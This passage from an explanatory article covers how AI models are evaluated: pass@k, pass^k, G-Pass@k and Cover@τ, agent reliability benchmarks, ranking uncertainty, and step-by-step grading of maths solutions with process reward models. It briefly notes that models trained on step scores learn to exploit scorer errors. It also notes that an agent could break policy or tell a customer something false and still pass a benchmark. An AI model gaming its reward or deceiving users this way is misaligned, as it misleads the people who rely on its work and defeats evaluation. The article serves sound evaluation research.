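Each term in the sum is the share of groups with exactly *j* successes, and the brackets under the sum round τ*k* up to a whole number. In the example with eight successes in ten, any group of eight attempts includes at most two failures, so G-Pass@8 is 1 when τ is 0.75, which requires six successes. It falls to 17/45, or 0.38, when τ is 0.875, and to 1/45 when τ is 1. The measure equals pass^k at τ = 1 and becomes pass@k as τ approaches 0, where one success is enough.

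Liu and colleagues drew 48 attempts per problem on LiveMathBench, a collection of competition and examination problems. GPT-4o scored 44.8% when it always took the likeliest token, but only 22.2% on G-Pass@16 at τ = 1, which requires all sixteen attempts to succeed. DeepSeek-R1, the steadiest model in the test, fell from 81.1% to 69.5%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher than Mistral-Large-Instruct on the likeliest-token measure (51.7% to 41.6%), but lower when all sixteen attempts had to succeed (29.0% to 32.9%). On one of the component sets, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 88.4% of problems at least once in sixteen attempts and 11.7% every time. These models are old now, and some of the drop from the likeliest-token scores may come from the change of temperature. That change doesn't affect the QwQ-32B-Preview comparison, because both of its figures come from the same samples.

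G-Pass@k still requires a choice of *k*. Cover@τ does without it, because it works directly with the success rate of each problem. If problem *i* of *T* has success rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$G(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } p_i \ge \tau}{T}$$

Plotting *G* for every τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that starts at 1 and falls. Its height at 0.2 is the share of problems the model solves at least 20% of the time, and its height at 0.8 is the share it solves at least 80% of the time. In practice, evaluators use observed success rates, which are unreliable near the threshold when there are few attempts. With ten attempts, a problem with a true success rate of 0.7 will appear to meet a threshold of 0.8 about 38% of the time.

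### One curve behind pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

*Beyond Pass@k* proves that pass@k is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve. The proof starts from a single problem with success rate *p*. The derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)<sup>*k*</sup> with respect to τ is *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, and the function is 0 at τ = 0, so

$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

The integral stops at *p*, so only thresholds that the problem meets contribute to it. One can equally integrate from 0 to 1 and multiply by a factor that is 1 when *p* ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Now average over all the problems. The left side becomes pass@k. On the right, the average of the factor at a given τ is the share of problems that meet the threshold, which is *G*(τ). Therefore

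$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The weights *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> add up to 1 and are the density of the Beta(1, *k*) distribution. When *k* is 1, the weight is the same everywhere, so pass@1 is the unweighted area under the curve. As *k* grows, the weight shifts towards τ = 0. Thresholds below 0.05 carry 5% of the weight at *k* = 1, 40% at *k* = 10 and 99.4% at *k* = 100. Pass@100 is therefore almost entirely an average of the curve's height at thresholds where a success rate of one in twenty would be enough.

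Pass^k is also a weighted average of the same curve, with weights *k*τ<sup>*k*−1</sup>, because *p<sup>k</sup>* is the integral of *k*τ<sup>*k*−1</sup> from 0 to *p*. These weights are the mirror image of those for pass@k, so at *k* = 100, thresholds above 0.95 carry 99.4% of the weight. For large *k*, pass@k and pass^k therefore describe opposite ends of the curve, while at *k* = 1 they are equal.

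*Beyond Pass@k* illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A solves each problem on half its attempts, while Model B solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| pass^10 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A's curve is flat at 1 up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to 0, while Model B's is flat at 0.5. Each model leads by 0.5 over half of the range, an area of 0.25, so their pass@1 scores are equal. For every *k* above 1, A scores higher on pass@k and B scores higher on pass^k.

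When one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, no such conflict can arise. The weights are never negative, so that model does at least as well on pass@k and pass^k for every *k*. The conflict comes from curves that cross, and a single summary number hides the crossing. A table of pass@k for every *k* up to *n* would contain the same information as the observed curve, because those values fix how many problems had each number of successes, but few readers could extract it. (The curves for models before and after reinforcement learning come up later, with the dispute that prompted the measure.)

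### Agents that succeed once and then fail

Two real models show nearly this contrast. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) extended the *τ-bench* design to build Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks from retail, hospitality, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. An agent has to question a simulated user, follow company policy and leave the records in exactly the right state, without changing anything else. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

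| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.31% | 57.37% |
| pass@20 | 71.01% | 93.89% |
| pass^20 (plug-in) | 46.89% | 17.60% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra are practically equal on an average attempt. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of all the models, but it solved only 68 tasks in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every attempt and never solved 147 others. It ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, just behind Claude Opus 5.

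The pass^20 figures in the table use the plug-in formula. Li and colleagues chose it because the estimate from groups is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. With 20 attempts, the estimate from groups is the share of tasks solved every time, which is 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The published 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is 241 out of 507, and 241 is the number of tasks it solved every time. This suggests the published column mixes the two estimators. The order of the top models is the same with either estimator, but Kimi-K3's figure is about a third higher with the plug-in formula.

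Coding agents show a similar drop with only three attempts. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) has 284 tasks, written by professional engineers, that involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or restructuring code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex program, solved 43.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 29.2% in all three. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, solved 41.9% on an average attempt and the same 29.2% in all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.4%.

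Some of this inconsistency may come from the grading. A language-model judge checks each attempt against a list of yes-or-no requirements, and an answer about a codebase must meet all of them, 10.5 on average. If a judge got 1% of these verdicts wrong at random, about one attempt in ten would receive at least one wrong verdict. A good attempt fails if even one of its verdicts is wrong, and the task then earns no credit under pass^3.

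Changing a single condition and measuring pass^k again can show where inconsistency comes from. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) did this with OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. In the paper's strongest example, an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten, so the outcome of roughly two tasks in five depended on the attempt. The researchers then altered the sampling, the environment and the instructions, and ran each task three times.

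| Change | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness in the model's sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 |
| | OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.416 |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 |
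| | GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 |

Removing the randomness helped two of the three models and hurt the third, and none became fully consistent. Clearer instructions helped more reliably. Many of the original instructions had several reasonable readings but the checker accepted only one, so an agent that chose different readings on different attempts failed some of them. The people who rewrote the instructions consulted the checker and tried not to give away the solution, but they may still have made some tasks easier as well as clearer. Even so, the result shows that vague instructions cause part of the apparent agent unreliability measured by pass^k.

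In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task from *τ-bench* and from GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over these 24 months, the paper's overall reliability score rose only slightly, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA.

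The score combines several things, including how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The part that concerns repeated success is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} (2\hat p_i - 1)^2$$

where the observed success rate on task *i* is $\hat p_i$. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. It also equals 1 when the agent always fails. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on capability. A consequence is that an agent lowers its score on a task by progressing from no successes to one success in two. Slow growth in this measure is therefore compatible with rapid growth in the number of tasks that agents solve every time.

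The formula may also explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a small model that fails the same hard tasks on every run gets full marks for consistency on them. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that a larger model varies more because it can solve a task in several ways. Pass^k would separate these explanations because it gives credit only for repeated success.

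METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses success thresholds in a different kind of score, the time horizon. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time that tasks take human experts, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50% and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. The 80% threshold resembles Cover@0.8, but it applies to the average over tasks of similar length. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour might solve every one-hour task four times in five, or it might always solve four-fifths of such tasks and never solve the rest. Telling these cases apart would require repeated attempts at each task.

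### How many attempts a ranking needs

Random variation in a score can easily exceed the gap between two models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports a spread of 5 to 15 points for single runs (see Section 1). The paper calls this a standard deviation, but if attempts at 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of solving each question. The larger figures probably describe the full range over the 20 runs. Averaging ten runs, which the paper recommends as a minimum, would reduce a standard deviation of 9.1 points to 2.9.

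For the models that the paper lists, developers computed AIME scores from anywhere between one and 64 attempts per question. The paper also reports differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 when the same models ran on five computer clusters. Leftover random variation could account for some of these differences, but more runs on one cluster won't remove any part that comes from the hardware.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, treat the score as an unknown quantity and calculate how uncertain it is. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability for every possible success rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. If all success rates are equally likely at the start, then after *c* successes in *N* attempts the best estimate for a question is

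$$m = \frac{c+1}{N+2}$$

Eight successes in ten give 0.75 instead of 0.8, because ten attempts are weak evidence and the starting assumption pulls the estimate towards one half. A model's score is the average of *m* over the *M* questions, and its standard deviation σ follows from

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M^2(N+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i(1-m_i)$$

Ranking models by this score gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy (pass@1), but the score also comes with an error bar. For 30 questions with estimates around 0.5 and ten attempts each, σ is about 2.5 points, so two such models must be about 6 points apart for 95% confidence in their order. With 80 attempts per question, a gap of about 2.3 points is enough.

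Hariri and colleagues made 80 attempts per question on four sets of competition problems and recorded how many it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into its final order. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), the ranking settled after 44 attempts using average accuracy and about 70 using the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and about 49. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle within 80 attempts. With 20 models, it did not settle on any of the four sets. Models with similar success rates are hard to rank. In a simulation of two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts put them in the right order 84% of the time, and 95% confidence required about 199.

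The comparison with pass@k isn't quite fair, because every measure was judged by how well it matched a final ranking by average accuracy. Ranking models by how dependably they succeed may give a different order, as the example of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 shows. But the warning about few attempts applies even more strongly to pass^k, because one failure can change a task's estimate so much.

More attempts also can't make up for a small set of questions. The error bar above covers only uncertainty in a model's success rate on these particular 30 questions, not how well it would do on 30 others. Thinkingbox-Bench has 507 tasks, and its standard errors, which account for the choice of tasks, are between 1.5 and 2.1 points for most of the stronger models. With 30 tasks of the same kind, they would be about four times as large, however many times each model repeated each task. Even with all 507,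 the margins for pass^20 are too wide to separate Claude Opus 5 (43.2% to 51.8%) from GPT-6 Astra (42.6% to 51.2%), though both are clearly ahead of Kimi-K3.

### Rewording and renumbering the problem

So far, consistency has meant success on repeated attempts at one problem, but a model can also be consistent or inconsistent across versions of a problem. A model that relies on the false theorem from the opening example is right about 7<sup>100</sup> every time but wrong about the next three powers.

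| Problem | Correct remainder | Answer from the false theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 7<sup>100</sup> divided by 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7<sup>101</sup> divided by 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7<sup>102</sup> divided by 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7<sup>103</sup> divided by 5 | 3 | 1 |

On the first row alone, the model's pass^k is 1 for every *k*. Across the four versions, its pass@1 is 0.25, and a score that required success on all four would be 0.

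Rewording a question leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer may still pass if it recognises the problem. Changing the numbers usually changes the answer, so the memorised one no longer works. But new numbers won't expose every shortcut. In the Section 1 question, the model found −5 instead of 5 and the absolute value hid the error, as it would hide the same sign error with any other numbers. Exposing such an error requires changing the feature of the question that makes the faulty method work, which in this case is the absolute value.

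Rabanser and colleagues tested models on five paraphrases of each task's instructions, written by GPT-4o. They also made tool calls fail at random and changed the names and formats of data fields. Most models coped well with the failed tool calls and the new formats. Paraphrases caused larger losses for many models, though the size of the loss varied widely and the latest models showed modest improvement.

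Their measure of this divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and caps the ratio at 1. It can miss changes on individual tasks. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1, although the wording decided the outcome of 20 tasks. Comparing results task by task would reveal this. The cosmetic changes in the OSWorld experiment were a similar test, and their effects were compared task by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more reliable on some tasks and less reliable on others, with a net loss of 20.

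New editions of a competition provide a looser test, because the questions change but the style and intended difficulty stay about the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that models trained by reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the scores of models trained on worked solutions fell less. This suggests that some of the earlier success was specific to the 2024 questions, or to choices that developers had tuned on them. A harder exam in 2025 could also lower scores, but it wouldn't by itself explain why one group's scores fell further. *Beyond Pass@k* avoids reused questions by testing on problems that a program generates from templates.

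### Whether consistency shows reasoning

Requiring repeated success quickly filters out random guessing. A model that picks one of four options at random has a pass^8 of about 0.0015% but a pass@8 of 90%. Random guessing can't explain a high pass^k on questions with many possible answers.

Pass^k doesn't filter out guesses that never vary. A model that chooses option C on every four-option question will be right every time on about a quarter of them, so its pass^k is about 25% for any *k*, with no reasoning. Memorised answers and stable shortcuts, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64, also get full marks on the questions where they give the right answer, because they give it every time.

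Consistency also depends on settings that have nothing to do with reasoning. If an evaluator removes all randomness from a short-answer test, all *k* attempts at a question will be identical, so pass@1, pass@k and pass^k will be equal. The model will appear perfectly consistent, though its knowledge hasn't changed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that lower temperatures made scores more reproducible but reduced accuracy. A comparison of pass^k between two models therefore means little unless it states each model's temperature.

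An agent can behave badly and still reach the correct final state. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the right state, so the attempt passes. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the checks for 477 of the 507 tasks don't cover the agent's final message, so an agent could make the correct change, tell the customer something false about it, and still pass all 20 attempts.

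Errors in the other direction are also common. Pass^k magnifies the effect of any fault in the test environment. If the environment fails on 2% of attempts, a perfect agent will have a pass^20 of 67%, and nobody could tell from the score that the environment caused the failures. Thinkingbox-Bench counts system errors as failures, although its software retries some failed requests. If the simulated user invents a detail, an agent that acts on it may also fail a task that it handles correctly on every other attempt. Li and colleagues had two language-model judges check 19,390 of the simulated user's follow-up messages for invented or contradictory claims. The judges flagged 6.3%, and human reviewers agreed with about half of a sample of these flags.

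A competent agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on the corrected set, but consistency did not reliably improve. That makes sense because their formula gives an agent the same consistency score for failing a task all five times as for solving it all five times.

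## Grading solutions step by step: methods and findings

Pass@k and pass^k give every accepted answer the same credit, so a model that finds the remainder of 7<sup>100</sup> from a false theorem scores as well as one that derives it correctly. Telling the two apart requires grading the reasoning, which researchers do in five main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What the grader decides | What comes out |
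|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the first wrong step | The problem and a solution cut into numbered steps, often with a reference solution | Which step, if any, contains the earliest error | A step number, or "no error" |
| Trained step scorer (process reward model) | The problem and the solution up to a given step | How likely the step is to be correct | A number for each step, which a formula combines into one score |
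| Matching against reference steps | The solution and a short list of assertions that lead to the answer | Whether each step agrees with those assertions | The share of steps accepted, sometimes with deductions |
| Rubric marking | A whole proof and a marking scheme for that problem | How much of the scheme the proof satisfies | A mark, for example from 0 to 10 |
| Formal checking | A proof in a language such as Lean | Whether each inference follows from the rules | Accept or reject |

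Human markers usually stop at the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model must find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 with cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model subtracts 360 and correctly gets cos 208°. It then writes cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads to 28 instead of 152. The annotators marked that step as the first error. The next step replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which is true but no longer helps. People could disagree about whether such a step is "correct", so only the earliest error counts.

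### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Step scorers came out of research on training models. A reward model scores another model's solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes outcome reward models, which take a problem and a complete solution and estimate the probability that the final answer is right, from process reward models, which judge each step.

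*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move the model would have to undo to reach the solution. That step and everything after it counted as wrong. The researchers measured how often solutions with correct final answers contained at least one wrong step. Each system below drew 96 samples per problem and selected one.

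| Training | How it selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two systems that used a majority vote got almost the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on final answers made far more mistakes in the steps leading to its correct answers. Grading only the final answers would not have revealed this difference.

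The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. On easy word problems, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a correct answer is good evidence of correct steps. It would be weaker evidence on problems with more ways to reach the right answer by accident.

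*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before its training on human feedback), harder problems (MATH) and much more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A step scorer trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. When the scorer chose among many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

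The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of label differed. Step labels again produced better results. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step scorer picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

These scores still measure only final answers. The 78.2% counts solutions whose answer matched the key, and some of those may have contained bad steps. The labels also came mostly from solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues chose convincing ones to label because each was certain to contain a mistake that the scorer had overlooked. The collection would therefore have had few solutions that reached the right answer through bad steps.

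Most later work has tried to avoid paying people to label steps. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* points out that the label depends on which model writes the continuations, and that a model can reach the right answer after a bad step. The second weakness brings back the problem of lucky answers, which step labels were meant to solve.

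Automatic labels vary in quality. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a scorer trained on guessed step labels did very badly at locating errors. The best scorer in its comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, had additional large-scale step supervision. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labels for the 72-billion-parameter version of that scorer were also automatic, and combined sampled continuations with a language-model judge's verdicts. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead labels individual steps by checking them in Lean, then uses those labels to train a verifier that reads only ordinary prose. This replaces opinions with mechanical checks, at least for steps that can be translated into Lean.

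Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Correctness* that a model trained directly on step scores drifts towards unusual responses that the scorer misjudges, and learns to exploit these errors. They instead use the scores only to decide which solutions to train on. A benchmark doesn't train the models it tests, but developers could cause the same problem by tuning a model against a published step scorer.

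### How ProcessBench scores an error finder

*ProcessBench* is a widely used test of step scorers. It contains 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined. The researchers discarded the candidate solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total.

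The error finder under test has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A finder that passes every solution has *b* = 1 but *a* = 0, so it scores 0. One that names the right step in half of the flawed solutions and passes 90% of the flawless ones scores 0.64, below the ordinary average of 0.70. A step scorer gives each step a number, so it needs a cut-off to identify an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 0.5 and takes the first step below it as the error.

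In 2024, general language models with a suitable prompt did better than most specialised scorers. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 out of 100 across the four problem sets, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. A scorer trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues averaged 56.5, and the Math-Shepherd scorer averaged 31.5. All but one of the models did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K. *ProcessBench* suggests that general models do better because they can reason at length about a step before judging it.

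A year later, *ProcessBench* had become too easy as a test of whether models can tell that a solution contains an error. Wu and colleagues report that most of the long-reasoning models they tried scored above 90 on this task, measured with a slightly different F1 formula. The best scored about 80 when they had to name the exact step. The solutions in *ProcessBench* come from models that don't reason at length, and Wu and colleagues think newer models make subtler mistakes. They built a harder test, partly from newer models' solutions. At detecting whether a solution has an error, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 94.2 on *ProcessBench* and 75.4 on the harder test.

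### Long solutions and small error rates

Requiring every step to be correct makes the score depend heavily on the solution's length. If each step is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, a solution of *n* steps is entirely correct with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*.

| Chance that a step is correct | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
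| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 20-step solution without error 82% of the time and a 100-step solution 37% of the time. To do as well over 100 steps as over 20, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads the question may get ten steps wrong for that one reason, while a model that understands the problem may get them all right. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more solutions flawless than the formula predicts. Steps also differ in difficulty. In *ProcessBench*, a large share of first errors came early, typically in the second to sixth step on the two olympiad-level sets.

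The same arithmetic affects step scorers that multiply step probabilities, such as the one by Lightman and colleagues. If the scorer gives every step 0.99, a 20-step proof scores 0.82 and a 100-step proof 0.37, even though neither contains a step the scorer rated as likely wrong. This matters little when choosing between solutions of similar length to the same problem, but it would matter a lot in a benchmark that compared models whose solutions differ in length.

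### How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

An early check suggested that models rarely reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 correct GSM8K answers from Google's LaMDA model. Their detailed analysis attributes one to incorrect reasoning, though the paper's main text gives the number as two. Later studies of harder problems found much higher rates.

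| Problems | Models | Graders | Correct answers with flawed reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LaMDA 137B | The researchers | 1 of 50 (2%) | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Qwen and Llama models | Experts | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | *ProcessBench* |
| MATH | Qwen and Llama models | Experts | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | *ProcessBench* |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen and Llama models | Experts | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | *ProcessBench* |
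| Omni-MATH | Qwen and Llama models | Experts | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | *ProcessBench* |
| Chinese and international olympiads, and an online olympiad forum | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Mathematics graduate students | 59 of 117 (50.4%) | *Right Is Not Enough* |
| Mathematics problems (2,000 samples) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26.3% | Ye and colleagues |
| A training set of 674,000 solutions | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | A trained verifier, with a human check of 50 | About 7% | Wu and colleagues |

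The four rows from *ProcessBench* are the most informative, because the same procedure produced all of them. The rate rises from 3.5% on school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set, and it rises with difficulty for every model. The formula in Section 2 predicts this rise when valid solutions become rarer and lucky ones don't.

Even these rates aren't a forecast for any particular model, because the researchers balanced right and wrong answers and avoided taking too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models. They also discarded solutions when experts disagreed about where the first error was, even if the experts agreed that the solution was flawed. This may have lowered the rates.

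The strictness of the grading rule may affect the measured error rate as much as the difficulty of the problems. Uesato and colleagues had two people grade each solution to the grade-school arithmetic problems, and the 19.8% in their results is the average over raters. The figure is 7.9% if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found a bad step, and 31.7% if one rater is enough. These two sensible rules give rates that differ by a factor of four.

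Ye and colleagues give an example of a solution that no grader should pass, even though its final answer is correct. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. A model weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams against 8, so the second pair will normally sink whichever coin is counterfeit, and the weighing reveals almost nothing. The model draws conclusions from it anyway and answers "2".

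The 7% in the last row of the table is the estimated share of flawed solutions among those that had passed an answer check before they went into a training set. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier eight times on each of the 674,000 entries and flagged the 53,700 in which it reported an error at least six times. Human experts read 50 of the flagged entries and agreed with the verifier on 44, or 88%. Multiplying the flagged share by 88% gives 7.0%. The true rate could be higher, since the estimate leaves out flawed entries that the verifier didn't flag.

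Flawed solutions can make up most of the successes when a model gets many attempts. Mang and colleagues gave a small model trained on final answers 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Its pass@1024 was about 58% when only the answer counted and 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning. On the 32 shortcut-prone questions described in Section 1, 8 of 27 correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 came from flawed solutions.

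*Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a benchmark published by Zheng, Zhai and colleagues in February 2026, reports a lower figure, which should be interpreted with caution. The researchers gave 150 new problems to 14 models and had Gemini 3 Pro compare each step with a short list of reference steps. Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for process. The researchers call these "lucky guesses".

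A low score doesn't establish that a correct answer was a lucky guess. The score starts as the share of accepted steps, multiplied by ten. It then loses up to 3 points if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference and up to 5 points for an error, with the largest deduction for an error in the first step. If the judge rejects only the first step of a five-step solution of the expected length, the solution starts with 8 points, loses 5, and is classed as a lucky guess with a score of 3, even though the judge accepted four of its steps. A solution with one fatal gap near the end may well score above 3. The 6.6% is therefore the share of correct answers with low marks under this scheme, and it isn't comparable to the 51.8% from Omni-MATH, which measures something different.

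### Marking whole proofs

A correct answer is most likely to come with flawed reasoning on olympiad problems, because the answer is often easier to find than to prove. A contestant may guess from small cases which functions satisfy an equation and then need two pages to prove that there are no others. *Right Is Not Enough* included 31 problems of this kind from the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gave the right answer to 13 of them, but the graders accepted none of the arguments. Across the whole dataset, the graders classed 34% of the flawed solutions as guesses and 60% as logical fallacies.

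Olympiad markers award up to seven points for each written proof, so they can give credit for real progress in a proof they don't accept. When Petrov and colleagues had experts mark models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored below 5%. In July 2025, however, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, with proofs in ordinary prose. The result of 0 out of 13 is for two open models from early 2025 and doesn't show what the best systems can prove now.

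Human marking of this sort is slow, and Mang and colleagues automated it. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a separate marking scheme for each problem, with criteria aimed at known faults. For example, a scheme may require the solver to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a general rule instead of only testing a few cases. A smaller model then reads the problem, the scheme and the solution, and gives a mark from 0 to 10.

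The marks help identify flawed reasoning, but even full marks from this grader don't guarantee a valid proof. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those marked 0 had flawed reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those given the full 10.

### Choices that change the score

Some models put every line of algebra in its own paragraph, while others fit half a proof into one. These differences affect any score based on the share of correct steps. A solution with one mistake scores 90% when cut into ten steps and 98% when cut into fifty. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. *ProcessBench* removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical boundaries. This changed more than the line breaks in under 0.5% of cases, and *ProcessBench* dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The automatic checker in *Right Is Not Enough* joins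 any step shorter than 12 tokens to the next one.

Grading the whole solution avoids most of this trouble, since a proof with one error is invalid however it is divided into steps. But a proof with one slip then gets the same verdict as complete nonsense.

Reasoning models often try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A strict first-error rule fails such a chain of reasoning at the abandoned attempt, even if the final argument is perfect. Wu and colleagues address this by having a language model summarise the chain before the verifier looks for the first error. The summary keeps the steps that lead to the answer and drops dead ends, repeated calculations and abandoned assumptions.

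Grading a summary of the solution measures the quality of the model's final argument, which seems right for a proof that someone will read and use. It is less suitable for finding out how the model got there, because a summary can leave out a guess or quietly repair a gap. A summary can also introduce a gap. In the check of the training set, experts cleared six flagged solutions, and two of these were correct solutions that a poor summary had made look wrong.

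Most problems have several valid solutions, and a grader with only one reference may reject the others. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* also deducts points for length, so even a flawless solution can lose points. If the reference has five steps and a model writes eight correct ones, the formula takes off the maximum of 3 points, leaving 7. The researchers say that their reference steps don't prescribe how a model should write, but this deduction can penalize a model for writing more steps than the reference.

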